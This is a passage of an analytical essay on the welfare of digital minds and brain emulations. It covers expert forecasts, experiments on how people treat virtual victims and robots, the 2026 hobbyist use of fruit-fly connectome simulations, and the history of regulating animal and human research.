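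The survey answers still suggest that most voters would not find it absurd for a politician to propose safeguards for research on sentient AIs, and that a campaign could build on a widespread dislike of cruelty. They don't show how many votes such a campaign would win.

### What experts expected in 2025

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They counted 18 as researchers on digital minds, 18 as specialists in AI research and policy, 20 as philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven as professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Only two of the 67 said they worked in industry. Caviola and Saad found participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations, personal contacts and lists of authors who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. They acknowledge that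 this probably favoured people who think digital minds are likely and important.

The survey's definition of digital minds included brain emulations with subjective experience. But respondents were asked to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. Most people would take that to exclude an emulated mouse or fly, so the forecasts do not cover the emulations most likely to come first.

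The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that somebody will eventually create one. The median probabilities for particular dates were:

| Created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The median estimate for 2040 was about 50 per cent among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35 per cent among the academics, and 15 per cent among the professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they had less professional stake in the subject, and their lower estimate supports the suspicion that the whole sample leaned towards early dates.

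Respondents thought brain simulations were the type of digital mind most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be a trained AI system. Some said this was because whole-brain emulation is still far off. They expected companies to build most digital minds, mainly in the United States and China, and the number to grow fast. The median estimate was that within five years of the first one, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

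### Would the public recognise them?

For the questions about public reaction, Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a trained AI system created by 2040 and picture the world ten years later. About a quarter of the sample skipped these questions. Among the 51 who answered the first, the median estimate was that 60 per cent of citizens in countries with digital minds would believe that digital minds existed.

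Most of the reasons for expecting people to believe that digital minds have feelings involved contact with them. People attribute feelings to machines that behave like humans, some will become attached to an AI companion, and a digital mind could argue its case in words, which no animal can do. Excited media coverage might persuade others. Few of these reasons would apply to a disposable copy that runs for an hour inside a drug company and meets nobody.

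The reasons for expecting disbelief carry over to emulations more easily. Respondents said that societies tend to play down a group's welfare when recognising it would be inconvenient, citing animals and oppressed humans. Some people will hold on religious or philosophical grounds that only living tissue can feel, and others will find the idea outlandish. Respondents also thought developers might train AI systems not to claim feelings. That would be harder with an emulation, since changing its responses could spoil its value as a copy. However, a laboratory can leave its speech disconnected.

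One respondent suggested that people who depend economically on digital minds, and who think a real digital mind would deserve rights, could escape the conflict by deciding that these systems are not digital minds. If so, a strong public belief in rights might make recognition less likely. For example, a hospital that relied on emulated patients could accept every principle in the AIMS questionnaire and still insist that its own emulations felt nothing.

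Belief would not guarantee protection either. The median respondent expected 50 per cent of citizens to support basic protection from harm for digital minds, and 30 per cent to support civil rights such as self-ownership. These forecasts almost match the American public's answers in 2021, when 48 per cent supported welfare standards and 30 per cent supported legal rights, with people who had no opinion included in the total. The questions differ and the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the experts did not expect ten years of living alongside digital minds to win over many people who were unpersuaded before. Individual estimates for harm protection varied widely.

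Respondents agreed more closely that the public would underestimate the scale of the problem. Asked to predict how the typical citizen would judge the total welfare capacity of digital minds, they gave a median answer of 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly underestimates) to 7 (strongly overestimates). One reason was scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about harm to a thousand victims as about harm to ten.

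They also did not expect the issue to dominate politics. Their median estimate was a 37.5 per cent chance that rights for digital minds would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics within ten years of the first digital mind. Wars, job losses and other problems that affect humans directly would compete for attention, but capable digital minds might campaign for their own rights.

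Respondents to the survey were divided on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative on balance, leaning slightly towards positive. They were not asked for a probability of widespread mistreatment. Optimists thought developers would design digital minds to be happy, or that the minds could modify themselves. Pessimists expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. The optimists' reasons apply poorly to emulations used in research, since a pain study needs a copy that responds to pain as the original did.

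Caviola and Saad asked how good or bad a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only eight of 65 respondents thought it would be bad. Arguments in favour included that it would give time to improve the science and build institutions, so these respondents could support a ban for the sake of the minds themselves, unlike many cautious members of the public in the AIMS data.

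### How well forecasters read the public

One small check has tested whether forecasters can predict public opinion about digital minds. In March 2022, before publishing the first AIMS data, the Sentience Institute asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, to predict the answers to five questions. They underestimated support for a ban on sentient AI, support for legal rights, how important people consider AI welfare as a social issue, and the belief that AI may harm future generations. They overestimated only the share of people who think sentient AI is possible. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* gives a median forecast of 24.4 per cent for the ban question, less than half the actual figure.

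The institute's own researchers also tended to guess low. They gave ranges that they expected to contain the true answer 80 per cent of the time, but the true answer fell within the range for 53 of 77 items, or 69 per cent. Of the 24 misses, 18 were underestimates.

The four Metaculus underestimates do not establish that the public cares more about digital minds than experts think, or that the 2025 forecasts of recognition are therefore too low. Two of the four concerned hostility to AI or fear of it. All four were statements that respondents could agree with, and the published results left out people with no opinion. The fifth item was a yes-or-no question with a "not sure" option, and the "not sure" answers were kept in the total. A habit of agreeing with statements, together with the exclusion of people with no opinion, could produce much of this pattern even if the public had no hidden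 sympathy for machines.

The Metaculus users were also predicting the results of a questionnaire that people had already filled in, whereas Caviola and Saad's respondents were predicting how societies would react, perhaps decades from now, to digital minds, which may not yet exist. Nobody can score those predictions until ten years after the first digital mind appears, and scoring them will require agreement on when it appeared.

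## Experiments on how people judge and treat simulated minds

By changing one detail at a time and comparing responses, experimenters can study which features of a machine make people care about it, and whether someone who disapproves of cruelty to machines would refuse to take part in it. Surveys of general opinion about digital minds cannot show either. In the studies closest to emulations, people have judged a man who uploads his own mind, chosen between imaginary artificial beings, and given electric shocks to virtual people and robots.

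### Judging a man who uploads himself

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. The machines then shut down, his body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a seven-point scale.

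In one study, 160 visitors to a Finnish public library each read one of four versions of the story, in which the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In another, 221 visitors read that the scientist's heart either stopped or kept beating, in a story that either described his feelings after the transfer or left them out. None of these changes had a detectable effect on approval. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to the act of transferring a mind and that the destination doesn't matter. That conclusion is too strong, because only about 40 people read each of the four versions, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

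Readers' own attitudes predicted their answers better. Those who cared more about moral purity (such as decency and chastity) or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn the scientist. Science fiction fans were more likely to approve. These correlations were fairly weak. Among the 303 Finnish students in the last study, the three measures together explained about 9 per cent of the variation in approval. The average disgust rating was below 3 out of 7, so few readers can have found the story revolting. In a University of Helsinki press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggests that sexual disgust matters because digital copies could reproduce by dividing, like amoebas, which would make sex obsolete. None of the four studies tested this explanation.

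PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) describes a later survey of 1,007 people by Laakasuo's group. Participants were more likely to approve of uploading if they would sacrifice one person to benefit many, or if they scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. If the people who build emulations resemble those who approve of uploading, they may be more willing than most people to accept harm to a copy for the sake of a cure. This is only a guess, because participants judged a scientist who experimented on himself, and someone could condemn him but still want the resulting upload treated well.

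### Which features make harm seem worse

Market researchers use conjoint experiments to find out which features of a product matter most to buyers. Participants choose repeatedly between two products whose features vary at random. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature adds to the chance that people choose a product, because the other features balance out over thousands of choices. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) applied this method to artificial beings in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* They showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of descriptions each and asked which of the two beings it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of the 11 features studied.

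The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. For most features, it compares beings that had the feature "to a great extent" with beings that did not have it at all.

| Feature of the artificial being | Increase in the chance of being chosen as more wrong to harm |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
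| Has a human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts without human control | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Is highly intelligent, compared with somewhat intelligent | 8.4 |
| Exists for companionship, compared with scientific experiments | 8.2 |

Most differences between neighbouring rows are too small to be reliable, but the top five clearly had more effect than most of those below. Four of the top five concern how well the being treats people. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and so give it moral consideration only if it shows good intentions.

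An emulated mouse would have few of the features on this list. It would make no moral judgments, could not speak, and would exist for experiments. It might try to avoid damage, but only if the laboratory gave it a simulated body to move. An emulated human could have nearly all of these features except a physical body, if the laboratory connected its outputs. The researchers deliberately described what the beings did and made no claims about what they felt, so the second row measures the effect of expressing emotion. If a laboratory left an emulation's voice and face disconnected, observers would lose one of their strongest reasons to care about it.

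The results rank the features but don't show how wrong participants thought the harm was, because they had to pick one being from every pair even if they thought it was fine to harm both. The introduction mentioned virtual copies of human brains as one kind of artificial being, but the descriptions did not say which beings were copies. The participants came from Prolific, whose users showed less concern for AI than a representative sample in the AIMS research.

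People may also underestimate how much an emulation could suffer if they think of it as just another AI system. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people credited AI systems with a moderate ability to plan and act but little ability to sense and feel. An emulated mouse might instead feel a great deal but have little ability to plan.

### Giving shocks to a virtual woman

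In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The volunteers did not know that the man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 65 per cent of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated Milgram's procedure in virtual reality at University College London. A computer-generated woman replaced the actor, and all 34 participants knew she was not real. Twenty-three could see and hear her. She showed growing discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward at the nineteenth of the 20 shocks. The other 11 saw her only for a few seconds at the start, then received her answers as text, with no protests.

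All 11 participants in the text group gave every shock. Of the 23 who could see and hear the woman, six stopped early, and three of those refused only the last shock, after she had collapsed. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, but six of them gave every shock.

Many of the 23 participants who could see the woman were uncomfortable. Their group's average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end of the test, while the text group's finished only one beat above its resting rate. When the woman failed to answer the 28th question, those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before marking her wrong and giving the shock, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight read the question out again. Two admitted they had stressed the correct answers to help her.

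The groups were small. Even if seeing the woman had no effect on quitting, all six quitters would have been in the larger group, which saw her, by chance about one time in thirteen. There is stronger evidence that the groups differed in wanting to stop. Slater and colleagues also left out one participant who stopped after five shocks, which makes refusal look slightly rarer than it was. Because the hidden woman never protested, the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a victim from the effect of hearing her protest. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened if she had protested by text.

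*Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) later tested 40 male students with a virtual man as the victim. Six quit, but the rest still showed concern for him. Participants read the correct answers more loudly than the wrong ones, and the difference was larger than in a comparison group of 20 men who read the same words with no victim present. They also took longer over the last two shocks.

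Before the test, the researchers had asked half of the 40 to list good things about science and what they had in common with scientists. Compared with students who answered similar questions about student life, this group seemed to help the victim more and hesitated longer, yet reported a smaller rise in stress. With about 20 people in each group, the differences in helping and stress could be due to chance. If they are real, they suggest that researchers who believe in their work could feel concern for an emulated subject, make small efforts to help it, and continue the experiment with less discomfort than an outsider.

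### Harming robots

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, used a robot that could make facial expressions and shake its arms. As the voltage rose, it said that the shocks were hurting and begged the participant to stop. All 20 participants, students or staff at a Dutch university, went up to the maximum voltage. They showed compassion for the robot but always continued when the experimenter urged them to. In Milgram's version with the victim in the same room, only 40 per cent had gone that far. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments were done decades apart in different countries.

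In their second experiment, the researchers told 25 students to kill a small crawling robot with a hammer. Some robots were good at following a torch beam, and others were set up to be bad at it. The "stupid" robots received about three times as many blows. Students may have been reluctant to hurt a cleverer robot, but they may also have thought it was more expensive, or tried to finish it off quickly. The number of blows did not predict how badly the robot broke. A camera fault lost most of the sound recordings, so the researchers could not measure how long people hesitated. Several students said they disliked the task, and one called it inhumane.

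Switching a machine off is closer to deleting a copy. KAZU's *No Mercy For Robots* (2013) describes a 2007 experiment in which Bartneck tested whether people would turn off a robot while it pleaded for survival. Ladak and colleagues report that participants hesitated more to switch off agreeable robots than disagreeable ones. They also cite a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which users felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app. Unlike staff who run disposable copies, those users had formed a relationship with the chatbot.

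### Why distress did not lead more people to refuse

In these experiments, far more people felt uncomfortable than refused. Those who continued were not necessarily callous, since participants in the virtual-reality studies knew that nobody was being hurt, and some said they had to keep reminding themselves of this to continue. They had also agreed to take part, and an experimenter was sitting beside them. People working with an emulation could not be as sure that it felt nothing, so they might refuse more often. But many of Milgram's volunteers obeyed even though they believed they were hurting a real person.

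Seeing things from the victim's side may help. In *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020) placed men in a virtual bar where a group of male characters harassed a woman. Participants who had also experienced the scene from her position conformed less in a later Milgram scenario. Putting a technician in the position of an emulated mouse would be much harder.

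### When the copies are out of sight

A company's emulated mice would resemble the hidden woman in Slater's experiment more than the visible one, since staff would see only text or numbers. Staff would also have fewer chances to refuse. Each of Slater's participants decided 20 times whether to press the button, and everyone in the published results pressed it at least nine times. Those who quit did so as the woman's distress grew. A technician who starts a batch of 1,000 copies decides once, before any of them has reacted, and may come back the next morning to a finished table of results.

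Repetition would probably reduce any remaining discomfort, though the shock experiments didn't test this, since each person took part in only one short session. Those volunteers could also quit without penalty, whereas an employee who refused might lose their job. People who minded the work might never apply for it, or might soon leave.

A single objector may be enough to expose a laboratory. About a quarter of the people who could see and hear the virtual woman stopped early. If the same proportion of a 20-person team objected, that would be five people, and any of them might talk to a journalist. But this estimate assumes that the team can see and hear the copies suffer. Nobody stopped in the group that communicated with the woman only by text.

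These reactions also depend on appearances. Slater's virtual woman was a crude animation that felt nothing, yet she made people's hearts beat faster. A laboratory could connect its emulated mice to animated bodies so that staff would see them flinch, but staff would probably react much the same way to a flinching cartoon mouse with no emulated brain controlling it.

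## How people treated simulated fruit-fly brains in 2026

In 2026 anyone with a computer could do as they liked with a model built from the wiring of a real fruit fly's brain. No experimenter told users what to do, so their choices are in one way better evidence than the shock experiments. But nobody set up a comparison group, and the hobbyists who discussed whether their flies felt anything mostly thought they did not.

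### Eon's "uploaded" fly

On 8 March Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, announced on the social network X that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon is a San Francisco start-up that hopes eventually to emulate human brains. Its videos showed an animated fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal".

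Eon had assembled the fly mostly from other people's published work. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which the company posted two days later, describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Sugar or dust in the virtual world excites sensory neurons in the brain model that Philip Shiu, now at Eon, published in 2024. The program then reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. A living fly has more than 1,000 of these. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a fly's walk, move the legs, which changes what the fly senses next. Eon's engineers chose the links between brain and body by hand. They called the visual neurons' activity "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. The simulation also largely lacked hunger, hormones and learning.

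Viewers could not tell from the film how little the brain model contributed to the fly's behaviour. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that the controllers could produce walking and grooming on their own. A short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) would have produced much the same film. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers showed that a neural network based on a nematode worm's connectome could also move a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike walking is therefore poor evidence that a simulated fly brain is producing the movement.

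The scientists The Verge interviewed for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) were unimpressed. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said Eon's explanation was not enough to validate its claims. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained that Eon had never explained the "91% behavior accuracy" in Andregg's announcement. The figure matches the share of experimental predictions that Shiu's model got right in 2024. If it came from there, it describes a model without a body. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objected to the phrase "uploaded animal" because emulating a brain does not reproduce the rest of the animal.

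Andregg conceded that the copy was imperfect, but told the reporter that his group thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense" and could smell, see and taste. Saying it could see overstates the role of its visual activity, which hardly affects its behaviour. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* quotes the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who considers it a category error to infer experience from any simulation. Andregg's claim is doubtful even without accepting Friston's view, because the functionalist argument for experience applies to a faithful copy and this one was rough.

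Still, it was the manufacturer that raised the fly's interests. Andregg wrote that nobody knew what the fly experienced, that he took the possibility of experience seriously, and that Eon was working to give it a rich environment, "not just a test box". He gave no details or date. Eon has a commercial reason to suggest that digital minds can feel, because it hopes that people will one day want to upload themselves, and few would pay to become a copy that felt nothing. A drug company that experimented on the same copies would have an incentive to deny that they felt anything.

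People then argued about whether Eon had really uploaded a fly, and hardly discussed whether anyone might be mistreating one. The reporter noted that Eon could make 10,000 of the "same" fly and asked what would follow, but declined to discuss consciousness.

### The male fly map and what people built with it

By then, hobbyists were running their own simulated flies. *FlyBrain*, online by March, shows a fly in a web browser and lets the user feed it, touch it and change the light and temperature. By June, lixiang1076 had released *fly-brain*, a downloadable fly that users could reward with food or punish with an electric shock, and promised that it would remember. By August, DenisSergeevitch's *desktop-fly* had put one on the Mac desktop.

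On 3 September, the Janelia Research Campus, a Virginia laboratory of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), and partners including Google published the complete map of a male fly's central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count 125 million synaptic connections in the map, which anyone can download. Unlike the map Eon used, it includes the nerve cord, so a modeller can trace signals from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs.

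Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulated fly, based on the new map, in the building game Minecraft. Events in the game fed into the simulated neurons, whose activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed, looked for food or fled. His post drew tens of millions of views, according to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026). On 6 September Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, announced that he was training a fly brain to play the 1993 shooting game Doom. The next day Jessica Paquette posted a video of a fly brain playing Super Mario 64, in which Mario kept bumping into walls, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). Other people got simulated flies to park a car, solve a Rubik's Cube, carve a kebab and dance to "YMCA". By 26 September the blogger Matt Webb's *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*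 (2026) had linked to a list of hundreds of such projects.

Free data alone cannot explain the rush. Eleven months earlier, HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) had announced that the data and the tools for using them were free to researchers worldwide. In *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Business Standard, Arie Matsliah of Princeton pointed to AI coding tools, which now let people make a simulation with a few simple prompts. Paquette said that OpenAI's GPT Astra had written all of her Mario program. Google's publicity and the first popular posts presumably helped too. Evidently, a brain map can be online for most of a year and get little use, then spread within days once the tools are easy and somebody has shown what to do with it.

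### How the game reaches the neurons

*The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how one Minecraft add-on works. Its developer gave every neuron the simple "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule that Shiu's model also uses, with a brief rest after each pulse. Food, light and attacks in the game become inputs to the network, and its activity steers the fly.

The original table of connections between neurons takes up about 1.1 gigabytes. The developer left out every connection with fewer than five synaptic contacts and kept 6.3 million connections, containing some 90 million synapses. In a compact format these take up 46.6 megabytes, or about 23 megabytes after compression, which is no more than a few phone photographs. The file comes with the add-on, so players never have to contact Janelia's servers, and Janelia has no obvious way of knowing how many copies are running.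 Janelia's licence lets anyone reuse the data if they give credit. An emulated mouse could not spread as easily, because at one or two terabytes it would be at least 20,000 times the size of the 46.6-megabyte fly file.

Wormuth's Doom project added a form of punishment. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the program turns the resulting activity into game controls. When an enemy hits the player's character, the program stimulates two PPL101 neurons, which release dopamine, a chemical that brains use in learning. Wormuth intends this as reinforcement, to teach the model to avoid whatever led to the damage. Business Standard reports that killing an enemy also triggers a dopamine signal as a reward. The training has not worked very well. Wormuth said the fly had managed to kill an enemy but probably hadn't learned that this was what it needed to do.

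He also had a simulated fly trade $100 in real bitcoin. According to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra*, the program splits an image of the price chart between the fly's two simulated eyes. A profit activates fifteen reward neurons, and a loss activates two that process unpleasant stimuli. The fly was about a dollar ahead before the price fell.

These signals can fairly be called "punishment" because of the job they do in training, but there is good reason to think that they could not hurt the systems receiving them. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the projects whose source code he could find, and most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, admitted that she had overtrained it on one song and that it made little use of what it saw. Other developers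 had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it could do the task, and Mineault says that the fly's wiring then has little to do with the result. The fly connectome, like any other, also leaves out much of what governs how neurons affect one another.

Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, that the virtual brains are not conscious and that nothing is being tormented. His evidence firmly establishes the first point. The other two also assume that whatever the models leave out is necessary for feeling, which no accepted test can confirm. But functionalists would want a much more faithful copy before accepting that it felt pain, and their opponents would not accept that any program did, so both have reason to agree with him about these flies.

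Counting projects also exaggerates how many brain models are running. According to its web page, the blackjack game *FlyJack* is based on real wiring and a real simulation, but the leg movements are scripted animations and each decision replays one of five recorded runs. Playing a hand therefore does not start a new simulation.

### Amusement, pity and unease

Most of the developers were joking. Mark Unthank, whose fly parked a car after hundreds of failed attempts, said the goal was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do". Mineault describes people on X competing to outdo one another and launching joke cryptocurrencies. According to Huxiu, the most disputed project was by AI researcher Nico Christie, who altered circuits involved in courtship and watched how the male fly's neurons responded to different stimuli. His project was also the closest to what a laboratory might do to an emulated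 animal.

Nelson Spruston, the executive director of Janelia, told reporters that he had never imagined this use of the map, but found it exciting and fun and thought it demonstrated "the power of open science". HHMI, which runs Janelia, helped fund the map, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, so his comment is the closest thing to a funder's response in the press coverage. The reports by Business Standard, Gizmodo, Huxiu and Qubit mention no ethics committee, regulator or animal-welfare organisation, though such bodies may have commented elsewhere.

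A few people felt sorry for the flies. Qubit reports that somebody pitied them enough to build a "fly heaven" with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees, though the same article says that no conscious being suffers in any of the projects. One Reddit user described what was happening as torture. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan rejected that word in *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل*, arguing that a wiring map is no more alive than a map of the metro. The writer was more interested in what people had chosen to do with a digital copy of a small nervous system. They had sent it into battle and punished it for losing, when they could have put it in a garden. The "fly heaven" was such a garden, but it was one project among hundreds.

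Webb felt what he called "moral queasiness" and tried to work out why. He thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient. He eats meat, accepts animal testing, and says it would be absurd to stop the projects when science has used uncountable millions of living flies. The lack of respect bothers him. The map came from a living animal, and people who treat it as a toy may do the same with a map of a cat or a human baby. He also thinks sentient software may one day descend from something like the fly connectome. He would like people to start practising respect and gratitude in small ways, though he admits he is an outlier.

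Webb offers no evidence that disrespect would spread from flies to cats in this way, and it is hard to know whether it would. People have long swatted flies while pampering cats. His worry is more convincing about software than about feelings, because programs written for the fly could later run other brain maps, and their developers may keep the same habits, including using punishment signals, without reconsidering them.

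### Why people might treat a mouse or a person differently

The hobbyists had good reasons to think they were hurting nobody, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they thought otherwise. The closest case to that came in March, when Andregg told his followers that the fly might have experiences. Elon Musk replied "wow", and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called the fly a living being. Neither response suggests much concern for the fly. But Andregg claimed that it was conscious only later, in an interview, and by then neuroscientists were disputing almost everything he had said.

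Many people would also kill a real fly without hesitation, and even a perfect emulation might get no more sympathy than a real one. People who would happily punish a model fly might still refuse to punish a simulated mouse that squealed and tried to escape, or an emulated person who could ask them to stop.

Other differences suggest that laboratories might behave worse than the hobbyists. The hobbyists gained a joke and some attention, so they had little to lose by stopping, whereas a company with a promising Alzheimer's drug would have far more. The hobbyists also published videos and often their code, which let Mineault check what they had done. A company would have strong reasons to keep its experiments private.

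The hobbyists also weren't a representative sample of the public, because they chose to take part. Anyone who found the idea distasteful could ignore it and leave no trace. Tens of millions of views show that people were curious, but not that they approved.

Most viewers could not judge whether the flies felt anything. They had to rely on developers such as Smith, who said that he was not simulating a real fly's consciousness, and on a few experts who explained why. Those assurances were probably right in September 2026, but anyone running a much better model could offer the same ones. Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, though most forecasts expect mapping one to take far longer than that. Its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross described the step from fly to mouse as "one of scale, not of kind", according to Futurism. If developers get there by gradually adding learning,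 hormones and better neurons, it may not be obvious when they can no longer safely say that a simulation feels nothing.

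## How research on animals, people, embryos and brain tissue came to be regulated

Emulations would join other research subjects whose moral status people dispute or ignore. Legislators have already had to decide what scientists may do to animals, human beings, embryos and, most recently, brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Protection came at very different speeds in the four cases, and in each case it left some subjects out.

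### Animals

In August 1874 the French physiologist Eugene Magnan injected dogs with alcohol and absinthe at a meeting of the British Medical Association in Norwich, to show that this could bring on epilepsy. Some of the doctors watching were appalled, and the president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut one dog free and sent for the magistrates. Hamilton's *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* describes the trial that followed, in which the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals tried to use an 1822 law protecting large domestic animals. The case against three English doctors failed because they had arranged the demonstration but not taken part in it.

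The campaigner Frances Power Cobbe asked what scientists would do in private laboratories if they felt free to do this in front of the press. More than 600 people, including Tennyson, signed her petition. In May 1875 Parliament received two bills, one drafted at Cobbe's request and one that Charles Darwin had helped draft to block hers. Neither passed, and the government set up a Royal Commission. The physiologist Emmanuel Klein told the commission that he anaesthetised animals only to avoid being scratched. The historian Richard French thinks it would not have recommended any regulation without that testimony.

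The Cruelty to Animals Act became law in August 1876, two years after the Norwich demonstration, and was the first law in the world to regulate experiments on live animals. One leading physiologist estimated that Britain had only about fifteen experimental physiologists when the Act passed. Scientists needed a yearly licence from the Home Secretary, the support of a named scientific body and a professor, and registered premises that inspectors could visit. Experiments had to have a medically useful purpose.

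The *Cruelty to Animals Act, 1876* covered only vertebrates. The government's first draft would have banned experiments on dogs and cats, but the medical lobby got that changed, and the final version only required a special reason for using them without anaesthetic. Nobody could prosecute under the Act without the Home Secretary's permission. Section 6 also banned showing painful experiments to the general public. Campaigners had feared that such displays would coarsen the audience, but the ban also gave outsiders fewer chances to see what they might object to.

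Scientists soon gained a large say in how the law worked. From 1883 their main lobbying group reviewed licence applications for the Home Office, and according to Hamilton the number of licences rose a hundredfold in twenty years. This resembles the regulatory capture that Chomanski fears for emulations. A campaigners' memorial in London records that 19,084 animals died in British laboratories in 1903 and that 3,497,355 were used in experiments in 1984, under the same Act.

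Reforming the law took far longer than passing it. Hampson (1981), in *History of Animal Experimentation Control in the U.K*, notes that campaigners had been asking for reform for 105 years. Parliament finally replaced the Act in 1986 with one that requires the government to weigh an experiment's likely harm to the animals against its likely benefits. Ministers extended the new Act to one species of octopus in 1993. They added the other cephalopods, such as squid and cuttlefish, in 2013, 137 years after the first Act. According to Understanding Animal Research's *World Day for Animals in Laboratories*, the law now covers all vertebrates and cephalopods.

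In the United States, concern about dogs led Congress to act. Magazine reports in 1965 and 1966 described dealers who stole pets for laboratories and kept dogs in filthy conditions, and within a year Congress passed what became the Animal Welfare Act. It did not cover rats or mice. Congress widened the Act in 1970, but the Department of Agriculture used its discretion to exclude rats, mice and birds. After a lawsuit, the department agreed in 2000 to start regulating them. Congress responded in 2002 by amending the Act to exclude rats, mice and birds bred for research.

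The rats and mice that legislators excluded make up the great majority of laboratory mammals. Separate rules do protect those used in research that the US Public Health Service funds. The exclusion is relevant to digital minds because the first mammal that anyone emulates will probably be a mouse.

### Human subjects

People can object in words, and nobody seriously doubts that they suffer, but that has not always protected them from abusive research. In Nazi concentration camps, doctors froze, infected and poisoned prisoners in the name of research. In August 1947 an American military court in Nuremberg convicted 16 of 23 defendants and listed ten conditions for acceptable experiments, beginning with the subject's voluntary consent. Germany had had guidelines requiring consent since 1931, but they did not help prisoners whom the state had stopped treating as people with rights.

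Many American researchers saw the Nuremberg Code as a verdict on Nazis that had little bearing on their own work. Since 1932 the US Public Health Service had been following about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease developed untreated. Staff told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it.

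They reported this openly to other doctors, publishing their results in medical journals for decades. Peter Buxtun, an employee of the service, complained to his superiors in 1966. That year the service began to require ethical review of research it funded elsewhere, yet in 1969 a panel of experts let the service's own study continue. Buxtun eventually went to the press. The Associated Press ran the story in July 1972, and the study ended within months.

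In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required ethics committees at institutions that received federal health research money. It also created a commission whose Belmont Report, published in 1979, set out three principles. Researchers should respect people's choices, weigh a study's risks against its benefits, and avoid placing the risks on the people easiest to exploit. Most federal agencies adopted common regulations in 1991, but these still did not cover every privately funded study.

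The men in the Tuskegee study could speak for themselves throughout its forty years, but they did not know what researchers were doing to them, so they had no reason to complain. Most of the doctors who did know saw nothing wrong.

### Embryos and the 14-day limit

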